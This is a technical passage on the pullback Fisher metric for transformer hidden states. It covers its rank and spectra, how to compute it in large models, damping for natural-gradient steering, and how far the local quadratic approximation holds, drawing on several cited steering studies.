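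In most current transformers, the layer normalisation in each block does not by itself add exact zero-length directions to the pulled-back metric. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so its output stays the same if we add a constant to every coordinate or stretch the centred vector. Its Jacobian therefore sends both directions to zero. But the normalisation sits inside a residual block, which adds its result to the unnormalised input. The block's Jacobian is I + B J_LN, where J_LN is the Jacobian of the normalisation and B is the Jacobian of whatever follows it in the block. If J_LN v = 0, then (I + B J_LN)v = v, so the block leaves the step v unchanged.

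The last normalisation does remove these two directions (only one for RMSNorm), because nothing adds its input back afterwards. The removal is exact except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Directions with near-zero eigenvalues are much more common than directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero. If a layer shrinks every step, for example, more eigenvalues fall below any fixed threshold at its input than at its output. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe the concentration they measured as numerical, not as an exact loss of rank.

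Zero length also holds only locally. If a layer computes z₁ = h₁², then at h₁ = 0 the derivative is zero and G assigns the direction zero length, but moving h₁ to 1 changes z₁ by 1. For a smooth network, the KL divergence along a zero-length direction grows at most with the fourth power of a small step. Moving far without changing the prediction therefore requires taking short steps and recomputing the metric between them.

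Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, used the pullback metric to search for inputs that a model treats alike. Their SiMEC algorithm starts from the embeddings of an input, computes the pullback metric, picks a random eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, steps along it and repeats. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, follows eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues to reach inputs that the model treats differently. Both algorithms pull back the Euclidean metric on the outputs instead of the Fisher metric. This makes little difference for exact zeros, since a path along which the output stays constant has zero length under both metrics, but the two can differ in which directions have eigenvalues close to zero.

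They ran both algorithms for 1,000 steps on eight sentences, using a BERT model that classifies hate speech, and decoded the altered embeddings into words. Under SiMEC, the probability of the original class stayed roughly constant and was higher than under SiMExp. Some SiMEC sentences still changed class, which isn't surprising because decoding replaces an embedding with a nearby word and so leaves the path. A small vision transformer trained on handwritten digits still classified one image of an "8" as an "8" after 1,000 SiMEC steps and decoding, but classified the SiMExp version as a "4".

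Classifiers suit this method because they have few outputs. With ten classes, the metric on the class probabilities has rank at most nine, so all but at most nine dimensions of the embedding space have no effect on those probabilities to first order. In a language model, H can have full rank, so there may be few or no directions with exactly zero effect, only directions with a small one.

### What counts as the output

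So far, "the output" has meant the next-token distribution at the position of h. At the final layer of a transformer, this distribution captures the full effect of z, because z affects later text only through the choice of next token. An earlier hidden state can also affect later text through attention, because later positions read from it in the layers above. Changing it can therefore alter later tokens even when the next-token distribution at its own position stays the same.

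If the text that follows is fixed, we can include those positions by adding up their metrics:

G_total = Σ_s J_s^T H_s J_s

where s runs over the current and later positions, H_s is the final-layer matrix at position s, and J_s is the derivative of z at position s with respect to the one hidden state we change. Every term is zero or positive for any step, so adding positions can only lengthen it. A direction that was free for the next token may not be free for the paragraph. To measure the KL divergence between distributions over whole continuations, we average this sum over continuations that the unedited model would write.

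*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* defines an "information surplus", the information that a final hidden state carries about later tokens once the next one is known, and uses it to explain why methods that draft several tokens at once can work. This surplus is a reason to consider later tokens too, since a metric for the next token alone misses differences between hidden states that affect only later ones.

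Researchers mix these choices. Wang and colleagues measure only the next token. In Picozzi's steering experiments, the score he tries to raise can cover a whole continuation. For edits he reused across prompts, he optimised and evaluated on different outputs. He built the metric from predictions at the end of each reference prompt, but measured the disturbance by feeding the model a fixed continuation and summing the KL divergence over its positions.

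How much the output can matter is clearest in vision models, where several decoders can share the same features. Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, measured effective rank for six combinations of model, decoder and layer, and got values from 9 to 282. Both extremes came from the same model, VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. The low value belongs to its camera-position output, which consists of only nine numbers, and the high one to its depth map. (They took the depth measurement at the input to the decoder, so the layers don't match exactly.)

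Changing the metric *on* the output mattered much less in the one reported case. Replacing the Euclidean metric on the camera output with one suited to rotations hardly changed the ranking of image patches by importance, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the two rankings.

### Spectra at intermediate layers

Wang and colleagues measured G in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 hidden dimensions, and in two models with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 hidden dimensions. They define effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of G's eigenvalues, after scaling them to sum to one. It equals the full dimension if all eigenvalues are the same and 1 if only one is nonzero. Picozzi instead counts the eigenvalues above a threshold, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

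| Model | Layer | Median effective rank | Share of hidden dimension | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 9.5 × 10⁷ |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 7.1 × 10⁷ |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 5.0 × 10⁷ |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 4.9 × 10⁷ |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 4.25 | 0.10% | 1.2 × 10⁴ |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 5.63 | 0.14% | 4.0 × 10³ |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 4.45 | 0.11% | 3.9 × 10³ |
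| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 3.15 | 0.08% | 1.2 × 10⁵ |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 4.54 | 0.11% | 1.8 × 10⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 6.07 | 0.15% | 2.9 × 10³ |

In GPT-2 Small, even the best multiple of the identity approximates G with an error of 98% to over 99% of G's Frobenius norm. Assuming that equal-sized steering steps change the output distribution equally in every direction is therefore a poor approximation at every layer tested.

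For the larger models, Wang and colleagues kept only about 50 leading directions, so the effective rank could not exceed roughly 1.2% of the hidden dimension. These models' condition numbers look better than GPT-2's because they compare the largest eigenvalue with the smallest one *kept*, so they don't show that the larger models have a flatter metric.

I would still expect the effective rank to be low. (If the discarded directions held a tenth of the total weight, spread evenly, Llama's 4.25 at layer 8 would rise to about 12, which is 0.3% of the dimension.)

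The choice of contexts also lowers the figure. The cases for the larger models came from the steering experiments, where Wang and colleagues accepted a context only if its three most likely next tokens were all verb forms under study and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. Such concentrated predictions give H a low effective rank before any Jacobian is applied, so ordinary text would probably give higher values.

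In all three models, the condition number is highest at the earliest layer. Wang and colleagues prove that carrying the metric back through one layer can multiply the condition number by at most the square of the condition number of that layer's Jacobian. If each block changes a step by at most a tenth of its length, the limit is about 1.5 per block, which would allow a 37-fold increase over nine blocks. In the toy example, the limit is 45 and the actual value is 42. GPT-2 Small's condition number only doubles between layers 11 and 3, far below such worst cases. Its effective rank falls sevenfold over the same layers, so most of the change is in how the weight is spread among the eigenvalues, not in the ratio of the largest to the smallest.

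### Using H without the Jacobian

Using H instead of G at the earlier layer is wrong in principle, but it takes much less compute, and J might be close enough to the identity to leave out because the blocks of a transformer add to a shared residual stream. It is wrong because H doesn't change when we change the coordinates of h, whereas a metric on h has to. The step H^-1 q therefore depends on the coordinates, just as a Euclidean step does.

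Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this omission. They steered verbs from one form to another, such as "run" to "runs", using directions computed from the identity, H and G, and kept the covector and the rest of the procedure the same. They compared the off-target KL, which measures the disturbance to the rest of the vocabulary, at equal changes in the verb form. The ratios below divide the median case's off-target KL under H by that under G, so a value above 1 means less disturbance under G.

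| Model | Layer | Ratio when both methods reached all four targets (cases) | Ratio when both reached the same single target (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 1.35 (108) | – |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 1.62 (121) | – |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 2.72 (109) | – |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 2.60 (86) | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0.98 (18) | 1.11 (146) |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 1.16 (5) | 2.60 (135) |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 1.33 (5) | 2.98 (81) |
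| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 1.41 (22) | 1.52 (169) |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 1.98 (12) | 1.91 (105) |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 3.56 (13) | 2.45 (138) |

Wang and colleagues write that G did better in every cell they measured, but the 0.98 at Llama's layer 8 contradicts this. The evidence is weak for Llama-3-8B but good for GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, where every ratio in the first column is statistically significant. The samples are small because steering with H reached only 22% to 37% of the targets on Llama and 13% to 20% on Qwen. The comparison leaves out those failures, which probably makes H look better than it is.

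On the two larger models, H barely redirected the covector. The median cosine between q and the resulting direction was between 0.90 and 0.95, so the outcome was close to Euclidean steering. H redirected the covector more in GPT-2 Small, but the result was worse than Euclidean steering at three of the four layers.

The ratios mostly grow towards the output, even though J should be nearer to the identity, and H nearer to G, when fewer layers are left. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. The final normalisation may be the cause, though they did not test it. Its learned scales stretch the coordinates of z by different amounts, so J can be far from the identity even when no blocks remain. At Qwen's layer 27, steering with G was no longer distinguishable from Euclidean steering, yet H did worse than G in all 13 cases where both reached every target.

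## Computing the metric in large models

In a model with 8 billion parameters, a hidden state typically has d = 4,096 coordinates and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens or more. G then has 16.8 million entries, which take up only 67 MB. The main difficulty is computing the Jacobian J. Each backward pass through the layers above h gives one row of J, so the whole matrix takes 4,096 passes and is valid for only one hidden state. H also changes with every prediction, and forming it takes about 1.7 trillion multiplications for 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues steer a hidden state in 30 steps, so computing J exactly at every step would take about 123,000 passes per context.

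Most uses of the metric don't need the full matrix G. The KL divergence predicted for a step v, the leading eigenvectors of G and the natural-gradient direction can all be computed from matrix-vector products with G, which take much less compute than forming G itself.

### Multiplying by G without forming it

Since G = J^T H J, we can compute Gv from right to left:

Gv = J^T (H (Jv))

| Stage | Calculation | Cost at d = 4,096 |
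|---|---|---|
| Push v forward | Jv, the resulting change in z | Two forward passes through the layers above h |
| Apply H | Find each logit's change, subtract the probability-weighted mean change, multiply by the token's probability, and multiply by W^T | 8 million multiplications for 1,000 tokens, 800 million for 100,000 |
| Pull back | J^T u, where u is the result of applying H | One backward pass through the same layers |

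The two-layer example from the previous section shows the steps. For v = (1, −1), Jv is (0, −0.5). Multiplying by H gives (0, −0.18), and multiplying that by J^T gives (0, −0.09), the same result as computing Gv directly. The inner product of v and Gv is 0.09, so a step of 0.1v has a predicted KL divergence of 0.00045 nats, as before.

The first stage takes two forward passes because Wang and colleagues estimate Jv with a finite difference:

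Jv ≈ ( f(h + εv) − f(h − εv) ) / 2ε, with ε = 0.0001

Central differences approximate Jv with an error of order ε² from the curvature of f. Repeated runs reportedly agree to machine precision, but that agreement doesn't reveal rounding error, which dividing by 2ε magnifies 5,000-fold. Picozzi instead computes Jv by automatic differentiation, using two backward passes. Forward-mode automatic differentiation would need only one pass, but it conflicts with the fused kernels that large models use for speed.

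The last stage is exact up to rounding. Automatic differentiation treats u as a constant and returns the gradient of u · f(h) with respect to h, which is J^T u.

Numerical precision matters because the eigenvalues of G span many orders of magnitude. Picozzi runs all his solves in 32-bit arithmetic. When he repeated some in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, the absolute cosine between the 32-bit and bfloat16 directions was between 0.06 and 0.54. He tested only two contexts in each of two models, but a disagreement that large makes 16-bit solves hard to trust.

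### Keeping only the most probable tokens

Wang and colleagues keep only the 1,000 most probable tokens when they apply H in the 8-billion-parameter models, and rescale those tokens' probabilities to sum to one. They report that these tokens account for almost all of the metric's weight and that keeping more or fewer tokens hardly changes the spectrum.

That may not hold for ordinary text, because Wang and colleagues selected contexts with concentrated predictions. In 94% of the contexts Picozzi examined, even the top 1,024 tokens together held less than 99% of the probability.

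Truncation removes any cost for disturbing the discarded tokens. With 1,000 tokens, H has rank at most 999, so at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions at z have zero length, even if the full H has none. A direction that reshuffles only rare tokens then looks free. The loss is probably small for the total KL divergence, but it could matter to someone who wants to protect a rare token. GPT-2 Small avoids the forced loss of rank, because its 768 dimensions are far fewer than the 5,000 tokens kept there. (Wang and colleagues call their GPT-2 calculations exact, but 5,000 tokens is only a tenth of the vocabulary.)

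Truncating the vocabulary also saves little time when computing a single product Gv. A pass through 24 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers takes about 5 billion multiplications per token position, several times more than applying H with the full vocabulary. Picozzi therefore uses every token when he computes Gv this way.

### Solving for a direction

The damped natural-gradient direction is the x that solves (G + αI)x = q. The conjugate gradient method finds it using only products of G with vectors, one per iteration. Each iteration moves the estimate along a new search direction, chosen so that the move doesn't undo progress along earlier ones.

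The number of iterations depends on the condition number κ of G + αI. If α is a fraction c of G's largest eigenvalue, κ is at most (1 + c)/c, however wide the model is. After t iterations, the error is at most

2 ( (√κ − 1) / (√κ + 1) )^t

times the initial error, measured in the norm that G + αI defines. Converting this to the ordinary Euclidean size of the residual, q − (G + αI)x, adds a factor of at most √κ. For c = 0.01, κ is at most 101 and the error bound shrinks by about 18% per iteration. Picozzi concludes that 85 iterations are enough to reduce the residual to a millionth of its initial size. This is a worst case in exact arithmetic, and the method usually converges sooner when only a few eigenvalues are much larger than α.

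The Woodbury identity gives a direct solution for a truncated vocabulary. If we keep the set S of most probable tokens, we can write H as BB^T, where B has one column per token. Let M = J^T B, so that G = MM^T. Then

(G + αI)^-1 q = (1/α) ( q − M (αI + M^T M)^-1 M^T q )

With 512 tokens, computing M takes 512 backward passes, and the matrix left to invert is 512 × 512, with one row and one column per token. The answer is exact for the truncated prediction, and once we have M, we can solve for any number of concept covectors without further passes. Conjugate gradients would take at most 85 products for one covector, but would have to start again for each new one.

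For models with up to 1,024 hidden dimensions, Picozzi found that he could compute the whole spectrum faster by forming the truncated matrix and diagonalising it than by using matrix-free methods.

### Fifty directions and a frozen Jacobian

Wang and colleagues use a randomised decomposition for the larger models. Multiplying a random vector by G stretches it most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so a batch of such products reveals roughly where those eigenvectors lie. The procedure has four steps:

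1. Multiply G by 70 random vectors.
2. Find 70 perpendicular unit vectors that span the results, and call the matrix of these vectors Q.
3. Multiply G by each column of Q and form the 70 × 70 matrix Q^T G Q.
4. Diagonalise this small matrix and keep the 50 largest eigenvalues with their eigenvectors.

The computation takes 140 matrix-vector products with G. Wang and colleagues' estimate of roughly 280 forward passes leaves out the 140 backward passes, which bring the total to about 420 passes. Building J exactly would take about ten times as many.

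Wang and colleagues then solve for the direction inside the 50-dimensional subspace. The solution can't use the other 4,046 directions, although moving along many of them would probably change the output distribution very little. The Woodbury identity and conjugate gradients keep these directions, and the damping determines how heavily movement along them is penalized. Wang and colleagues defend the cut-off because 50 is well above the effective ranks they measured, but they calculated those ranks from the same 50 directions.

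A larger saving comes from freezing the Jacobian. As h moves, they update H and the covector q but keep the Jacobian J₀ from the starting point:

G_t = J₀^T H_t J₀

Each of the 30 steps then takes about two more passes, so a case takes around 480 passes in total instead of 123,000. This method doesn't account for changes in how the later layers respond as h moves away from its starting point. It also keeps the 50 directions fixed, so it can miss a direction that becomes important along the way.

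Wang and colleagues write that recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times more computation and was less accurate, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of updating it. They give no measurements for this comparison. If they are right, noise in the estimates is probably the cause, since an exact Jacobian at the current point describes that point at least as well as an old one does. On GPT-2 Small, where forming J was feasible, they recomputed it at every step.

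### How much damping to add

Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, damping replaces the factor 1/λ in the inverse with 1/(λ + α). The damped step therefore keeps a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the undamped movement. That fraction is about 99% when λ = 100α, 50% when λ = α, and about 1% when λ = α/100.

A fixed α would have a much larger effect in contexts where the model is more confident, because G shrinks as confidence grows. In the earlier two-token example, the metric is proportional to p(1 − p). If we set α to 1% of the largest eigenvalue at even odds, the same α would be 25% of the largest eigenvalue at p = 0.99 and 2.5 times as large as it at p = 0.999. At p = 0.999, the damped direction would be close to q itself, which is the Euclidean choice. Setting α in proportion to the spectrum of G prevents this.

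The two rules from the previous section both scale α in this way. Picozzi's α depends on the largest eigenvalue, which he estimates by multiplying a vector by G a few times. Wang and colleagues use the median eigenvalue. In GPT-2 Small, they take it from the spectrum of a 768 × 768 matrix, but in the larger models they take it only from the leading directions that the decomposition keeps, so it lies around the 25th largest eigenvalue. The same rule can therefore produce much heavier damping in the larger models, relative to the full spectrum.

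Wang and colleagues prove that damping changes the step by at most α/(m(m + α)) times the length of q, where m is the smallest positive eigenvalue of G. This bound is useful only if α is well below m. They set α to the median positive eigenvalue, so about half of the positive eigenvalues are smaller than α. The damped step moves less than half as far as the undamped step along the eigenvectors for those smaller eigenvalues.

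With heavier damping, the solve takes less computation, but the metric's possible advantage over a Euclidean step shrinks. Picozzi proves that this advantage never grows as α increases, and disappears in the limit, if we measure both steps with the damped metric. The table applies his two bounds to four levels of damping. The last column gives the largest factor by which a Euclidean step's measured size could exceed that of the best step for the same first-order change in the score.

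| α as a share of the largest eigenvalue | Iterations needed, at most | Euclidean cost relative to the best, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 85 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 285 | 251 |
| 0.01% | 956 | 2,501 |

Reducing the damping tenfold thus roughly triples the worst-case work and raises the upper bound on the advantage about tenfold. The actual gain rarely reaches this bound and depends on how q is spread over the eigenvectors. Weak damping also allows long steps in directions where G is tiny, and the quadratic approximation may fail before the end of such a step.

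### A learned imitation of the metric

Another option is to train a small network whose pullback metric resembles G, as *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) did for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its prompts cover weekdays, months, letters and ages, asking, for example, which weekday comes a certain number of days after another.

For each task, they train an encoder φ that maps the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state at layer 28 to between 7 and 91 numbers, one for each possible answer. The main training term compares pairs of prompts. It pushes the Euclidean distance between two encodings towards the Hellinger distance between the model's two predictions:

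d(p, p′) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √p′‖

For nearby distributions, the square of this distance is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so both give the Fisher metric up to a constant factor. The metric on hidden states is then J_φ^T J_φ + εI, where J_φ is the encoder's Jacobian and ε is a small constant. The encoder has about 2.3 million weights, compared with about 650 million in three transformer layers of Llama, so each product with the metric takes far less compute.

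The imitation differs from G because Oozeer and colleagues compute distances from the probabilities of the answer tokens and group all other tokens into a single "other" category. A step that only moves probability among those other tokens has zero length in the metric they are imitating. Unlike G, that metric therefore doesn't penalize such changes to unrelated predictions.

The training data also leave much of the metric undetermined. The weekday encoder was trained on 823 prompts, which span at most 823 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the data don't determine its derivatives in the remaining directions. The training term gives only slightly more weight to pairs with similar predictions, with weights between 0.90 and 1, although these pairs matter most for a local metric.

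It is unclear how well the encoder matches the exact metric, because Oozeer and colleagues write in one place that they did not implement the exact version, and in another that they computed it for weekdays and that the encoder reproduces it. They point out that only about three layers remain above layer 28, so exact products would take relatively little compute. A learned substitute would save more compute at earlier layers, but it would also have to approximate a more complicated function there.

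### What the calculations cost

Wang and colleagues report the total computing time for their steering experiments, where a case is one context at one layer.

| Model | Cases | GPU-hours | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 600 | 31.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 450 | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 900 | 30.8 | 2.1 |

GPT-2 Small took longer per case than the other models, which have about 65 times as many parameters. This is probably because Wang and colleagues recomputed its full Jacobian at every step. GPT-2 Small needed 16 GB of GPU memory, and the larger models needed at least 48 GB in practice.

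Picozzi ran full solves on a GPU for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For a model with 6.9 billion, he computed spectra of H, which don't require J, and did a limited set of pullback calculations with help from the CPU. Most of his runs used a single GPU with 32 GB of memory. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weights of the 6.9-billion-parameter model alone take up nearly 28 GB, so his hardware probably limited model size more than the method did.

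A global whitened inner product takes far less compute to use repeatedly. It requires the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary, which takes about |V|d² multiplications, where |V| is the number of tokens. For Llama-3-8B, with about 128,000 tokens, this is 2.2 trillion. The 420 passes of one randomised decomposition at layer 8 also take about 2.2 trillion multiplications, even if each pass processes only one token position, and the result applies to only one context at that layer. The covariance can be reused for every hidden state, and once it is inverted, converting a covector into a movement takes a single matrix–vector product of 17 million multiplications.

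## How far from a point the metric can be trusted

The formula ½ δ^T G δ uses the metric G at the starting state. Moving the hidden state changes both the model's predictions and the metric, so the formula becomes less accurate with distance. How quickly this happens depends on the direction of the step, the confidence of the prediction and the layers above.

### The third-order terms

In the three-token example, "east" has a probability of 0.954 at the state (2, −0.752). For a step of 0.65 along the first axis, the formula gives 0.020 nats in both directions, but the exact KL divergences differ by a factor of two.

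| Step | Quadratic formula | With third-order term | Exact KL | Metric on this axis after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.65 | 0.0200 | 0.0131 | 0.0146 | 0.034 |
| −0.65 | 0.0200 | 0.0268 | 0.0290 | 0.261 |

The metric's value on this axis is 0.095 at the starting point. Moving towards "east" makes the prediction more confident and shrinks the metric, so the KL divergence over the step is smaller than the formula predicts. Moving away from "east" has the opposite effect.

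At an internal layer, there is also a contribution from the network's own curvature. Picozzi derives both terms. Let a_y be the first-order change in the logit of token y, and let b_y be the logit's second derivative along the step, so that the logit changes by about a_y + ½ b_y. Then

KL ≈ ½ Var(a) + ⅙ E[(a − ā)³] + ½ Cov(a, b)

where the averages use the starting probabilities and ā is the mean of a. The first term is the quadratic formula. The second comes from the softmax and measures how lopsided the logit changes are. The third comes from the curvature of the layers above and is zero at the final layer, where the logits are linear in z.

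At the state (0, −0.752), "east" and "west" are equally likely and the softmax term vanishes along the first axis, so only the network's term remains. Suppose an earlier layer computes z₁ = h₁ + h₁². From h₁ = 0, the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.0045 nats for a step of 0.1 in either direction. The exact divergence is 0.0054 nats for the positive step, which moves z₁ by 0.11, and 0.0036 nats for the negative step, which moves z₁ by 0.09.

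Both third-order terms change sign when the step is reversed, so averaging the KL divergences for two opposite steps cancels them, and subtracting one divergence from the other isolates them. Picozzi used such differences to check the expansion on four prompts at three layers of Pythia-410M. The mean absolute error in the third-order term was 0.345 with the softmax term alone and 0.0176 with the network's term added, so most of what the softmax term missed came from the layers above. Four prompts are few, but the result suggests that an error estimate based only on the final softmax could be badly wrong at internal layers.

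### A guaranteed radius

Wang and colleagues derive a step length within which the quadratic formula is guaranteed to be accurate. Let m be the smallest positive eigenvalue of G on the subspace where they solve for the direction. The quadratic cost of a step δ is then at least ½ m‖δ‖². If the remaining terms never exceed C‖δ‖³ within some reference distance, they are at most a fraction η of the quadratic cost whenever

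‖δ‖ ≤ η m / (2C)

and δ also stays within the reference distance. They call this limit the critical radius.

The limit is strict because it has to hold in every direction, including the one with the smallest eigenvalue. For a step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the same argument allows a length of ηλ/(2C). When the condition number is in the tens of millions, as in GPT-2 Small, the allowed lengths in different directions can differ by the same factor. The strict limit is still partly justified because natural-gradient steps favour directions with small eigenvalues, where the quadratic term is small and higher-order terms can exceed it.

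Wang and colleagues then tested what happens beyond the radius. They used synthetic softmax models small enough for them to compute the exact direction that minimises KL divergence. They ran 300 cases for each of three widths, with a requested concept change of 0.1. The figures below are medians.

| Model | Step length divided by critical radius | Cosine between natural-gradient and best direction | KL of Euclidean step divided by KL of natural-gradient step |
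|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1,183 | 0.997 | 2.39 |
| Small | 82 | 1.000 | 1.58 |
| Medium | 288 | 1.000 | 1.80 |

The direction stayed close to the best one far outside the guaranteed radius. But the distances are large multiples of that radius partly because the radius is so small, and a synthetic model lacks the many layers of a transformer. The study suggests that the radius is smaller than necessary, but it is weaker evidence that large steps are safe in real models.

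### Why the direction can outlast the cost estimate

A step's direction can be nearly optimal even when the formula misestimates its KL divergence. Suppose we want to lower the logit of "east" by 0.65 from the confident state. The natural-gradient step is (−0.65, −0.313). The formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.0145 nats for this step, but the exact value is 0.0228, about 57% higher. The best possible step, (−0.65, −0.302), has the same exact divergence to four decimal places, while the Euclidean step, (−0.65, 0), has a divergence of 0.0290 nats.

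The reason is that an objective changes very little near its minimum. The step can be written as ρu, where ρ is the requested change in the concept score. For small ρ, the third-order terms change the objective by a fraction proportional to ρ and shift the best u by an amount proportional to ρ. But using the u found without those terms raises the objective only by a fraction proportional to ρ². Since the step is ρu, the shift in u changes the step by an amount of order ρ². Wang and colleagues also state that the step's deviation is of this order, but they offer only numerical support.

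How much an error in a step's direction increases the KL divergence also depends on where the error points. Wang and colleagues prove that, under the quadratic formula, a step that differs from the best one by e but produces the same first-order change in the concept increases the divergence by ½ e^T G e. If e has no component along the k leading eigenvectors of G, this increase is at most half the next eigenvalue times ‖e‖². Two steps with a low cosine similarity can therefore produce nearly equal divergences.

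All of this applies to a single step from one starting state. The best direction changes over a longer path, so steering methods often recompute it along the way.

### Predictions against measurements

Picozzi compared the formula with the exact KL divergence in 99 measurements on 11 models from six families, ranging from 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He changed hidden states at points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each network. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The prediction used no fitted scale, so this is good evidence that the pullback metric is correct at internal layers. However, he chose small steps, so the test does not show how far from the starting point the agreement extends.

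He also tested a related prediction for larger interventions. He used the metric at the starting state to predict the ratio between the output disturbance from a Euclidean step and that from a damped natural-gradient step with the same effect on the objective. He then measured this ratio at three intervention sizes, using 3,515 measurements on the same number of models and families as before.

| Relative size of intervention | Measured advantage divided by predicted advantage |
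|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.918 |
| 0.03 | 0.860 |
| 0.10 | 0.755 |

A predicted tenfold advantage would therefore shrink to about 9.2-fold, 8.6-fold and 7.6-fold. The ratio fell with both increases in step size in all 11 models. These figures don't measure the error in either step's KL divergence, because errors that affect both steps equally cancel in the ratio.

The softmax's third-order term partly predicts which cases lose the most advantage. For moderate interventions in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Picozzi found rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.75 between this term and the loss of advantage. The correlation changed sign for stronger interventions, so a third-order correction can't extend the local formula indefinitely.

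The formula can also rank much coarser changes. In Pythia-410M, Picozzi switched off individual features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at once. Across 303 such changes, predicted and exact KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997. Ranking was easier because the changes varied in size, and the strength of the feature's activation alone gave a correlation of 0.896. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted values are right.

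### Comparing distant states

For two states that are far apart, we can add up short steps instead of using one metric for the whole distance. The length of a path h(s), with s running from 0 to 1, is

L = ∫ √( h′(s)^T G(h(s)) h′(s) ) ds

where h′(s) is the path's rate of change. The distance between the states is the length of the shortest path. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* shows that a straight line approximates this path when the states are close and the space's curvature is bounded, with a gap that shrinks as the square of their separation.

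Another option is to compare only the two output distributions. If we take the square root of every probability, each distribution becomes a vector of length 1. The Fisher–Rao distance is twice the angle between two such vectors:

d(p, p′) = 2 arccos Σ_y √( p(y) p′(y) )

The Hellinger distance, which Oozeer and colleagues used to train their encoder, is proportional to the straight-line distance between the two distributions' vectors of square-root probabilities. For nearby distributions, half the squared Fisher–Rao distance approximates the KL divergence.

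In the three-token example, the states (−2, −0.752) and (2, −0.752) strongly favour "west" and "east" respectively.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Quadratic formula at either state | 0.76 nats |
| Exact KL divergence | 3.75 nats |
| Length of the straight path | 2.60 |
| Length of the shortest path | 2.56 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 2.56 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.84 |

The length of the shortest path equals the Fisher–Rao distance here because z can produce every distribution along it. That is not generally true in a real model, so *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* gives the Fisher–Rao distance only as a lower bound on the path distance.

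The direct distance between two states can be zero even when the path between them has a positive length. If a layer computes z₁ = h₁², the states h₁ = −1 and h₁ = 1 give the same prediction, so every direct distance between them is zero. But any path from one to the other must pass through h₁ = 0, where the prediction is different. With z₂ fixed at −0.752, the straight path has a length of about 1.7. Unlike a direct distance, a path length depends on the intermediate states, some of which may be states that no text would produce.

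Direct distances also have upper limits, which are π for Fisher–Rao and 1 for Hellinger. The distance between two distributions with almost no overlap is close to the limit whether or not their likely tokens are related. KL divergence has no upper limit and can be very large when the second distribution gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the first.

Adding up the KL divergences of successive steps does not give a distance either. Each divergence is about half the squared length of its step, so doubling the number of equal steps along a path roughly halves the total. Totals are comparable only if we account for step size.

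Direct distances take much less compute because they need only the two predictions, and they can be compared across models with different hidden spaces. Picozzi calculated Fisher–Rao distances between the predictions for 200 sentence openings in each of ten models. The rankings of these distances had a mean correlation of 0.88 between models, compared with 0.62 for cosine distances between middle-layer hidden states. In another comparison, the choice of direct distance mattered little. Agreement between models was 0.952 for Fisher–Rao, 0.935 for total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) and 0.892 for Euclidean distance between probabilities.

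### Saturated predictions

The metric nearly vanishes where the model is almost certain of the next token, so it is little help there in predicting what a larger step would do. At z = (6, −0.752), "east" has a probability of 0.9994. The table follows a straight line from there to (−6, −0.752), where "west" has the same probability.

| Share of the way | Quadratic formula (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
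|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.010 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 0.023 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 0.041 | 12.0 |

The formula is too low by a factor of about 77 at the halfway point and about 290 at the end. A small value of δ^T G δ can therefore mean either that a direction has little effect on the prediction or that the prediction hasn't started to change yet. A single forward pass of the edited state through the remaining layers distinguishes the two. Researchers can also use this check to choose a step size that stays within a KL limit.

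### Plateaus in trained models

Experiments on trained models have found activation plateaus, which are ranges of perturbation over which later hidden states or predictions hardly change. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that KL divergence rose sharply only after a perturbation had replaced more than 40% of the original hidden state. KL divergence followed a similar step-like curve when the perturbation was applied linearly just before the unembedding matrix, so the softmax alone can produce a plateau, as in the table above.

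A divergence that stays nearly flat for small steps is consistent with the local metric, because a quadratic function is also nearly flat around zero. Growth much faster than the square of the step suggests that the local approximation is failing. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) moved layer-6 hidden states by up to 101 units, while two real hidden states at that layer are about 82 units apart on average. Its largest perturbations therefore go well beyond a local test.

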